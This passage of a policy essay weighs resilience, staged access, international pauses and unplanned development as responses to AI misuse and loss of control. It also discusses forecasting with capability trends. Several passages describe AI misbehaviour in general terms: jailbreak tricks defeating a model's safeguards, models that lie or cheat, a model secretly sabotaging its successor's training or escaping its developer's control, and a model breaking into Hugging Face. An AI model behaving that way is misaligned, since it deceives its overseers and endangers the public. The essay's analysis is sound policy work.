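Suppose AI makes such attacks eight times as common. Expected damage returns to its old level if avoidance halves the number of attempts, defence halves the share that succeed and remedy halves the damage from each success, so no single measure has to be especially good. The formula overstates the benefits of resilience in some ways. Attackers who meet a strong defence may move to a weaker target, and a lower average is not very reassuring if a single success could kill millions of people.

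Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to keep adapting by assessing new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they work. Adaptation can start before a capability spreads. Two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to spread. But knowing about a danger doesn't ensure a prompt response. Society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

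### Adaptation buffers and the open-weight lag

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for this work an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can see what the best models will let an attacker do and ends when attackers can get models that do it.

Toner's argument depends on distinguishing policies that target the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help engineer smallpox does not become harmless when a better model appears. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants at first, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large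 plot of land, since ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Trying to contain an AI capability forever would become invasive and ineffective in the same way.

Anyone can download open-weight models, so their lag behind closed models gives a rough measure of the buffer. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, came out on November 4 and matched a closed model released 64 days earlier. Several earlier open-weight flagships were two to six months behind.

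Raschka also gives a lag of 93 days for Kimi, as of December 3, which is the age of the best general ability that people can download today. The 64 days matter more for planning, because defenders had that long between the closed model's release and the open one's. They might have had longer if they had known what companies' private models could do.

How far open models lag depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can more easily tune their models for tests they can see. If so, the public results understate how much time the lag gives society to prepare.

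AISI, the UK government's testing body, estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar figure for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026.

The release of GLM-5.3 also ended one buffer, the time defenders had to prepare before a capability spread. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but withheld it from commercial release and gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, a little less than five months later. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*,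 published by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 too could build complete cyberattacks without human help.

Whether five months is enough depends on how long the protection takes to build. If it takes *L* months and open-weight models lag the frontier by *G* months, work has to start at least *L* − *G* months before the capability reaches the frontier. The first two rows of the table use the invented hospital figures from the section on adaptive governance, and the vaccine figure is also invented.

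| Protection | Months needed | Latest start with a 5-month lag | Latest start with a 2-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair contracts and practice with paper records | 4 | 1 month after the frontier model appears | 2 months before |
| All the hospital defences | 8 | 3 months before | 6 months before |
| A vaccine factory that can switch between diseases | 36 | 31 months before | 34 months before |

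A shorter lag matters a lot for quick measures but hardly at all for slow ones. The hospital ministry, whose main signpost was open-weight models, could also gain several months by watching closed ones. But even if it acted on the day a closed model reached the dangerous level, a five-month lag would leave its full defences three months late.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen a buffer: developers can delay a capability's spread for a limited time, and researchers can forecast the capability sooner. Toner thought the buffer for helping novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to do so. OpenAI's models were approaching its High threshold for biology in June 2025, and open-weight models would have matched their general ability by April 2026 even if they lagged by ten months. General ability is an imperfect guide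 to skill in biology, but the buffer may already have run out for a health agency still drafting its plan.

Toner doubts that society would cope well if several new threats arrived at once. Suppose each threat takes eight months to prepare for. If a new one appears once a year, an agency can finish preparing for it before the next arrives. If one appears every two months, the agency will be preparing for four at any time, even if the lag before capabilities spread never shrinks.

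### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience, but they are much less worried about AI transforming society suddenly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compared AI to electricity, cars and the internet, according to Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). In a set of slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

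They expect this because a new capability changes the economy only after someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Regulators may also have to approve it. A more capable model does not remove these steps. If the view is right, society will usually have time to notice problems and deal with them.

Thompson accepted much of this about jobs but not about danger. Thompson argued that AI develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling some products. In their 2026 reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The danger from misuse depends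 on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to help the defenders.

Resilience is attractive because it doesn't depend on a forecast of AI progress. Screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether the customer is an amateur following a chatbot's advice or a trained biologist who has never used one. Nonproliferation, the attempt to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, relies on a single chokepoint. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, that chokepoint could fail suddenly, and the damage would be worse in a society that had relied on it alone.

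Kapoor and Narayanan also think nonproliferation would give governments too much power. To enforce it seriously, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and decide which other models companies could release, and they might end up controlling which research people could publish. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The next powerful technology would also bring calls for new controls. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals. It later dropped the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

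They do not oppose every restriction. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it comes before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as modest by this standard. They think voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time. Their position is close to Toner's in practice, although Toner takes very fast progress much more seriously.

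Their best historical example is software that automatically searches for flaws. These tools have long outperformed unaided people, and anyone can download them, yet they came to be used mainly for defense because defenders had deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the work. This is reassuring about AI that finds flaws, but less so about models that also write the complete attack, because an attacker can use the result immediately while a defender still has to repair the flaw and distribute the repair.

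Slow diffusion is also a bigger problem for resilience than Kapoor and Narayanan allow. A hospital that wants to use AI to protect its computers has to buy a product, train its staff and change how it works. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these same steps to delay AI's economic effects, but attackers can skip them.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government does badly, whereas a president can act alone against a few AI companies. They want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking. This is sensible, but improving may take longer than a five-month buffer, and someone who doubts it will happen has a reason to accept cruder restrictions in the meantime.

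### Staged access for defenders

Staged access means giving a new model to selected defenders before everyone else. It uses a buffer that might otherwise be wasted, because most defenders can't prepare with a model they aren't allowed to use.

Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and Z.ai did a much shorter version with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai then let anyone download the model, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

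Two weeks may be long enough to test a model and warn the owners of important systems, but probably not long enough to repair much. Once defenders find a flaw, the software's maker has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Publishing the fix can also reveal the flaw to attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits from fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, using only about $1,000 of computing. Staged access is therefore worth more if software makers also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

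The hardest decision is who should get access to advanced defensive tools. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should have them too. Z.ai had a commercial interest in saying so, but its argument has merit because a scheme run by the developer lets one company decide whose systems get protection first. This is a small version of the concentrated power that worries Kapoor and Narayanan. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. Many of these would need skilled people as well as access, so Toner proposes a large programme to help infrastructure operators improve their security.

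A single company can't decide how much time society has to prepare. It can keep its own model restricted for years, but that time runs out when any developer releases a comparable model without strong safeguards.

### Defensive automation and biosecurity

If attacks happen at machine speed, some defences may need to work at that speed too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes a "digital immune system" made of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like, detect departures from it and contain the threat before people notice anything wrong. The models would also learn to recognise attack patterns such as phishing emails, credit-card fraud and dangerous DNA designs.

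False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose a hospital network handles a million events a day, one of which is an attack. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless events, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every attack. A person could ignore most of them, but a system that disconnected equipment every time would do more damage than many attackers. Automatic action makes most sense when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse, as when the system holds an email for an hour.

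Biological attacks require more than information. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that attackers also need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on these without controlling AI development. Companies that make DNA could screen their orders better, and governments could track dangerous materials. Trusted experts could try to get past these checks to find the gaps.

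Those measures are mostly avoidance. Toner's suggestions add defence and remedy, though Toner offers them as a sketch and not as expert advice. Governments could improve disease monitoring and stockpile protective equipment. They could also invest in vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many pathogens, and in factories that can expand production quickly. Nearly all of this would be useful in a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if AI-assisted attacks never came. The Institute for Progress recommends some similar investments as preparation for pacing.

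### When attackers move faster

Critics say that even good defenders will lose because attackers adapt more quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast. Attackers also need only one weak target. If each of 1,000 hospitals has a 99% chance of withstanding an attack, about ten will fail, and the chance that all 1,000 withstand it is less than one in 20,000.

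Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, to help defend itself when OpenAI's model broke in. But Hugging Face is an AI company, and few hospitals could have done the same.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has argued that the warnings about GLM-5.3 look overstated. According to *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model more than a month after its release. This is some evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but not much evidence about the longer run, because victims can take months to discover an attack and nobody can monitor a model that criminals run on their own computers. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, several simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, depending on the trick. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, but AISI also found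 that safeguards did little to prevent misuse when it tested earlier open-weight models.

The attacker's advantage matters most when the harm from one successful attack can spread. Hacking ten out of a thousand hospitals would be terrible, but the other 990 could take their patients. A single release of an engineered virus might reach every country before a vaccine was ready. The case for delaying the spread of dangerous biological capabilities is therefore stronger than for most hacking capabilities, even if the delay is only temporary.

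A related objection is that defences take years to build, while buffers last months. This is true of the slowest defences, such as replacing old hospital machines or building vaccine factories. The best answer is to start those projects now, without waiting for a dangerous model, and to save the buffer for work that depends on knowing what the model can do. This only works if governments will pay for protection from a danger that hasn't arrived, which they have often been reluctant to do.

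### Loss of control inside a company

Resilience helps much less if an AI system escapes human control inside the company that built it. There may be no adaptation buffer, because the threat is the company's newest model and defenders outside have only weaker ones. Toner explicitly excludes this risk from the argument for adaptation buffers. An article in Lawfare points out that government reviews focused on release could also miss it.

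Bernardi and colleagues discuss a case of loss of control in which companies, governments and armies gradually hand more decisions to AI. Society could limit automation in the most important roles, require human approval for some decisions and remove AI systems that made harmful ones. These measures would do little about a model that secretly sabotaged the training of its successor. Bernardi and colleagues also suggest investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish, which would help in both cases but changes the AI systems rather than the society around them.

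Defences outside the AI company still have some value. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped the model that broke into it. A model that tried to copy itself onto outside computers or steal money would face the same defences as a human criminal. But it might be better at hacking than any criminal, and it could do a lot of damage inside the AI company before it reached those defences.

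This is a frontier target in Toner's sense, so some of the controls that fail against terrorists are more useful here. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they have a better chance of limiting who can build a cluster with hundreds of thousands.

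## The cases against joint planning: stop development, or leave it unplanned

Adaptive rules, capability thresholds, pacing and resilience all assume that people can roughly predict which protections future AI models will require and have most of them ready in time. Two groups doubt this. One would stop developing more capable AI until researchers know how to make it safe, while the other would let development continue unplanned and fix problems as they appear.

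### No schedule for an unknown safeguard

People who want to stop AI development are mainly worried about superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In the lead-time example, a safeguard took *L* months to build, and planners could plan around that number. The most important safeguard for superintelligence is a reliable way to give it aims that people can accept, and nobody knows how to build one. *L* might be five years or fifty, so nobody can say how slow growth would have to be.

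Part of the difficulty is that a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set in training, not from code written line by line, and engineers can't search those numbers for the faulty one. Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that even Amodei accepts that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called in November for a pause in training frontier models.

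The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a detailed proposal for stopping development, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It points out that users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and that some models lie or cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts. Developers haven't solved these problems, which the paper considers far easier than controlling a superintelligence. They have made some progress since. OpenAI's Astra, for example, refused many more hacking requests than an earlier model, but a model that refuses bad requests won't necessarily let people correct it.

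Scher and colleagues don't need to be sure of disaster to make their case. They note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The AI Futures Project calls a full shutdown of this kind "Plan S". The agreement would sort training runs by how many arithmetic operations they use.

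| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without either |

The upper limit on computation is low. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

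To enforce the limits, governments would track down existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and inspections. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would check that chips in those facilities were running permitted models and not training new ones. A country that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then other efforts to disrupt its project.

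The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Better methods have been reducing the computation needed for a given capability to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, in a little over four years a developer could match today's largest permitted run with a hundredth of the computation (3^4.2 ≈ 100), and nobody would be monitoring that run. A single discovery could bring that date forward. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computation needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues think that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

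In November 2025, Scher and colleagues argued against waiting until models are closer to being dangerous, because the field has no reliable way to predict when that will be. They also wanted to act before anyone builds a dangerous model, or one that can automate much of AI research, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run such models as well as what they train. AI companies now use their models for a good deal of research work, so an agreement signed today would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models, which would be more intrusive than restricting training alone.

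*AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes other reasons people give for delaying a pause: a later pause would give safety researchers better models to study, advocates may have only enough political support for a few months of pause, and they may face a backlash if there is a pause and nothing bad happens. The backlash worry seems the most serious, since the public couldn't tell a successful pause from an unnecessary one.

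### Häggström's unseen edge

Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who came up with the image of the driver in the fog, thinks no speed is safe when the driver doesn't know where the edge is. He first compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50, then changed the 50 to 85 after Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period. If Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude, waiting 14 days each time delays that loss by 84 days, and only if no progress is made during the waits.

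How much slowing down helps depends on what makes the fog lift. Suppose the car will reach the edge in 10 months at 90 km/h, and each month there is a 5% chance that researchers learn to see the edge. The chance of seeing it in time is then about 40%. Slowing to 85 km/h raises that to 42%, slowing to 50 km/h raises it to 60%, and stopping gives researchers as long as they need.

Amodei could object that researchers learn about misalignment partly by studying more capable models, so stopping development too early might prevent them from ever understanding it well. But Amodei also describes today's models as an almost endless source of insight. If that is right, researchers could keep learning for a long time without a better model, and Häggström's argument still holds.

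### Pause first, then negotiate: Plan A

The AI Futures Project would use a stop as a first step. Lifland recommends that the US pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The acceptable results would be Plan S or Plan A, which the group published in July 2026. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

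AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains how it would work:

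1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find the existing ones. The Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each country can inspect.
3. From the early 2030s, they let companies train more capable models under a shared ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate.
4. In the mid-2030s they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans. For years, very large numbers of these AIs work on alignment in secured data centres, while other AIs and people watch them.
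5. Governments allow superintelligence only once they are very confident that it will be safe.

Plan A is therefore joint planning with a stop at the front. It argues against staying stopped because it expects any agreement to fall apart eventually. Alexander notes that the US–Russian nuclear arms treaties lasted a few decades and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two years. An AI treaty with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have a 46% chance of lasting 15 years but only a 21% chance of lasting 30. A country might also train a dangerous model on the hidden 1.5% of chips, which the Project thinks would take somewhat more than a decade.

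MIRI's Nate Soares, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, praises the scenario but doubts that it would work as written. He expects that people who use AIs to help study alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and then press ahead. Scher and colleagues similarly warn that early human-level AIs may not be able to solve alignment, and that more capable ones would be riskier to rely on. The choice between the two plans depends on whether a treaty is likely to fail before AI-assisted research succeeds. In an online discussion of the scenario, a member of the AI Futures Project wrote that Plan S "might even be better".

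### Rivals and lost benefits

A common reply to calls for a stop is that the wrong people would obey. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that a pause by the US alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions, and that the leaders would lose that lead by pausing. (Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect its views.)

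MIRI avoids most of this by asking for a global agreement. Häggström, by contrast, thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Alexander (2026) replies in *Against SURA* that if the cautious companies stop and the race continues, they also lose their best fallback, which is to use whatever lead they have for alignment research at the last moment. Irving (2026) suggests a compromise in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, in which a company would announce a pause, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This seems better than either extreme, but the company would have to decide when it had waited long enough while under pressure from its investors.

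A stop would also lead to deaths if AI could have cured diseases sooner. Alexander calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets", and adds that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Supporters of Plan A answer that it would delay most of the benefits by only a few years. "We're not exactly de-growthers", the Project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. Plan S is harder to defend on this point because, although it keeps existing models and specialised systems, people would have to do without whatever more general ones could have discovered.

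### The overhang objection

A ban on large training runs doesn't stop chips from improving or researchers from having ideas. People in the field call the potential that accumulates during a ban an overhang. When the ban ends, developers could use it all at once, and capability might jump further in a few months than it would have in years of steady growth. That would be an especially bad way to resume AI development, because nobody would have had a chance to learn from the models in between.

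Suppose a ban lasts five years and the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two and a half years. Suppose also that research at full speed cuts the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, as in MIRI's argument. The two effects multiply to lower the cost of reaching that capability.

| What continues during the ban | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total |
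|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and research | 4 times | 243 times | 972 times |
| Chips, with research at half speed | 4 times | 16 times | 62 times |
| Chips only | 4 times | None | 4 times |

Nearly all of the jump comes from research, so the objection is much stronger against a simple ban on large training runs than against MIRI's agreement. The first row is probably too high, because researchers can't tell whether many of their ideas work without large experiments. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale. But a machine-learning engineer, commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias, thought researchers already had more ideas than they had the computing power to try, and would use a pause to catch up.

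The jump is sudden only if the limit disappears all at once. Governments that could enforce a ban for five years could presumably also raise the limit step by step. The main danger is that the ban collapses, because nobody would then control how quickly companies used what had accumulated. Plan A is more exposed to this than Plan S because it lets countries keep building data centres. Plan A addresses the danger with "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. This might deter a race, but it would also give both countries a reason to attack data centres in a crisis.

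### The case for leaving AI unplanned

The economist Robin Hanson starts from the same ignorance as MIRI but opposes a pause. In an argument that readers discussed on Overcoming Bias, he sees little reason to expect people to get much better at controlling AI soon, so a pause would have nothing in particular to wait for. He also notes that the number of countries and companies that can afford powerful AI is rising fast, which makes a pause harder to enforce. A commenter on the site quotes him as saying that when societies have tried to manage big changes in the past, they have "typically just blocked change indefinitely".

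One reader replied that AI companies are making careless mistakes because they are in a hurry, and that these mistakes account for nearly half of the risk. Someone, evidently Hanson, responded that the same reasoning would justify regulating anything. The reader answered that they would apply it to every product "whose designers say it has a significant chance of conquering us". This is a good answer, and the rule is narrow enough to exclude most technology. But the reader's argument supports slowing down to use existing safety methods, and Hanson's point still counts against a stop that waits for new ones.

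People who oppose planning often point to how bad forecasts have been. One of Hanson's readers observed that almost everyone predicted AI would destroy jobs, and almost nobody predicted that building data centres would create so many. According to the forum post *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, the economist also sees the fear of mass unemployment as a repeat of earlier mistakes about new technology. Cochrane would rely on competition, the rule of law and strong democratic institutions rather than rules written for problems that haven't happened. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares the fear of extinction to an earlier scare. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted by Mowshowitz, finds the idea of a nearly all-powerful superintelligence so implausible that he hardly knows where to start.

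If the forecasts are wrong, rules based on them still have effects. Suppose a developer has to pay $20 million a year for auditors and safety cases. A company with tens of billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but a developer loses the exemption just as it grows large enough to challenge the leaders.

Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, agrees in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026) that the risks are real and that companies are proceeding without enough care. But he thinks Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is motivated by "crass self-interest" and elitism as well as sincere worry. He argues that people, companies and nations all behave badly when pressure pushes them out of balance, so it is a mistake to look for the right one to control AI.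 A regulator with the power to stop AI would be under the same pressures. Goertzel also thinks, however, that the imbalance usually comes from a struggle over limited resources, and an unregulated race between AI companies is such a struggle.

The other concern is state power. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, told the same panel as Hendrycks that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin reports. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. They answer that it would be worse to have no agreement, because control over superintelligence might then rest with as few as one to ten people at a private company. This answer is persuasive if one company pulls far ahead, but less so to someone who expects many companies to have similar models and keep one another in check.

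Some powerful people oppose planning. De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, cites a BBC report that the US president called the warnings about AI a hoax and said that only China benefits from them. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that AI should be left unregulated. Johnston advocates for the other side, and opponents of regulation say much the same about Amodei. Both accusations may be partly true, but neither shows whether AI is dangerous.

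### Harms that nobody can fix afterwards

Fixing problems as they appear works well when the first failures are small, visible and repairable. One of Hanson's readers gave the example of Waymo's driverless cars, whose engineers have strong commercial and legal reasons to prevent deaths. If a car hits someone because of a fault nobody foresaw, investigators can find the cause and the company can change the software in all the others.

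This doesn't work if humanity cannot recover from the first serious failure. Another reader pointed out that liability applies only after the damage is done, when a company may not have enough money to pay for it, and that an AI system outside human control would have no reason to fear a lawsuit. An engineered pandemic would be less extreme because humanity could recover from it, but lawsuits could not undo the deaths.

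Demanding proof before acting also affects which dangers get attention. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that policymakers need evidence, but warn that too high a standard leads to systematic neglect of certain risks. Even a very serious harm will have less evidence behind it if it has never happened than one that happens every week.

Having no plan doesn't guarantee less government either. Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. People who dislike Plan A should therefore compare it with what they expect governments to do in an emergency. Leicht expects crude bans from unprepared politicians. Governments imposing such bans in an emergency would have no time to write limits on their own powers, so someone who distrusts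 the state has a reason to want narrow rules drafted beforehand. The opposing worry is that once those rules exist, a government will use them without waiting for an emergency.

### Which error costs more

Neither MIRI nor Hanson thinks anyone can predict when AI will become dangerous. They draw opposite conclusions because they disagree about which mistake would be worse.

Let *p* be the chance that continuing leads to catastrophe. Continuing when AI is dangerous costs *D*, and stopping when it would have been safe costs *S*. Stopping is the better bet if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*, which means that

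*p* > *S* / (*S* + *D*).

| Relative cost of the two errors | Stop if the chance of catastrophe is above |
|---|---|
| Continuing wrongly is 99 times as bad | 1% |
| Continuing wrongly is 9 times as bad | 10% |
| They are equally bad | 50% |
| Stopping wrongly is 4 times as bad | 80% |

Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could therefore disagree completely about what to do. The formula assumes that a stop works. If a stop had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, the figure in the first row would rise from 1% to about 9%, so doubts about enforcement matter a lot even to people who fear extinction. The formula also leaves out pacing and every other option between the two extremes.

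Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, would choose the first row or something like it. Grace considers the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" next to those of underregulating it, and thinks that badly designed rules would mostly slow things down and that society would very likely start again after a stop. Grace compares refusing to stop for fear of never restarting to being on fire and not wanting anyone to put it out in case you can't get warm again.

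wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, is close to the last row. This LessWrong writer considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. AI progress currently depends on enormous investment, and a pause would probably frighten investors away and bring on an "AI winter". Progress would then have to wait for chips to get cheaper.

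This prediction is hard to combine with the overhang objection. If money and talent leave the field during a ban, fewer ideas and chips will accumulate, so progress will jump much less when the ban ends. If ideas and chips do accumulate, investors will have strong reason to return. Either could happen, but a critic who makes both arguments should say which is more likely.

Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) suggests how a temporary stop could become permanent without anyone planning it, and gives the example of Germany's moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but it had other sources of electricity, and other countries kept their reactors. Under a global AI ban, every country would give up something it might badly want, with no substitute, which makes Grace's view that people would resume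 development more plausible.

A very long delay might be acceptable to someone who gives enough weight to future generations. Barnett cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Few people would plan on that basis. For those who care mainly about people alive today, even a thirty-year delay would be a much greater loss, because many of those people would die before it ended.

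Distrust of government doesn't settle whether to stop AI development or leave it unplanned, either. The person who summarised Cochrane's argument for the forum agrees that governments would probably regulate AI badly, and therefore prefers an international pause, since officials would need less technical skill to enforce one than to judge which models are safe.

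## Does warning of dangerous capabilities come early enough?

People who want AI development to continue without ending in disaster have to notice dangers while there is still time to act. Capability thresholds depend on this, as do plans to stop later instead of now. Planners can get early warning by extrapolating from past growth, asking forecasters, or testing each new model.

### How fast capability is growing

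The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. Task length here is the time a person needs, and models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

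In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that task length had doubled about every 196 days over the whole record, but every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate for the period since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. Over the 14 months it took to build the safeguard in the lead-time example, task length would grow by a factor of about 6.5 at the slow end of that interval and 17 at the fast end.

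The trend is still more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, including those for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At 129 days per doubling, a forecast from METR's chart of when models will manage 40-hour tasks could then be about five months early or late, even if the trend holds perfectly.

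ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR's strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, which might bias the doubling time too. If they did, those tasks are longer than they look, and capability has grown faster than the chart suggests.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April, its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined this index and three other measures. Progress had sped up on three of the four, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, and as of August 2026 Epoch's index showed no later speed-up. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record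 174, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's Astra. That may be the start of a new speed-up, but one model isn't enough evidence to establish it.

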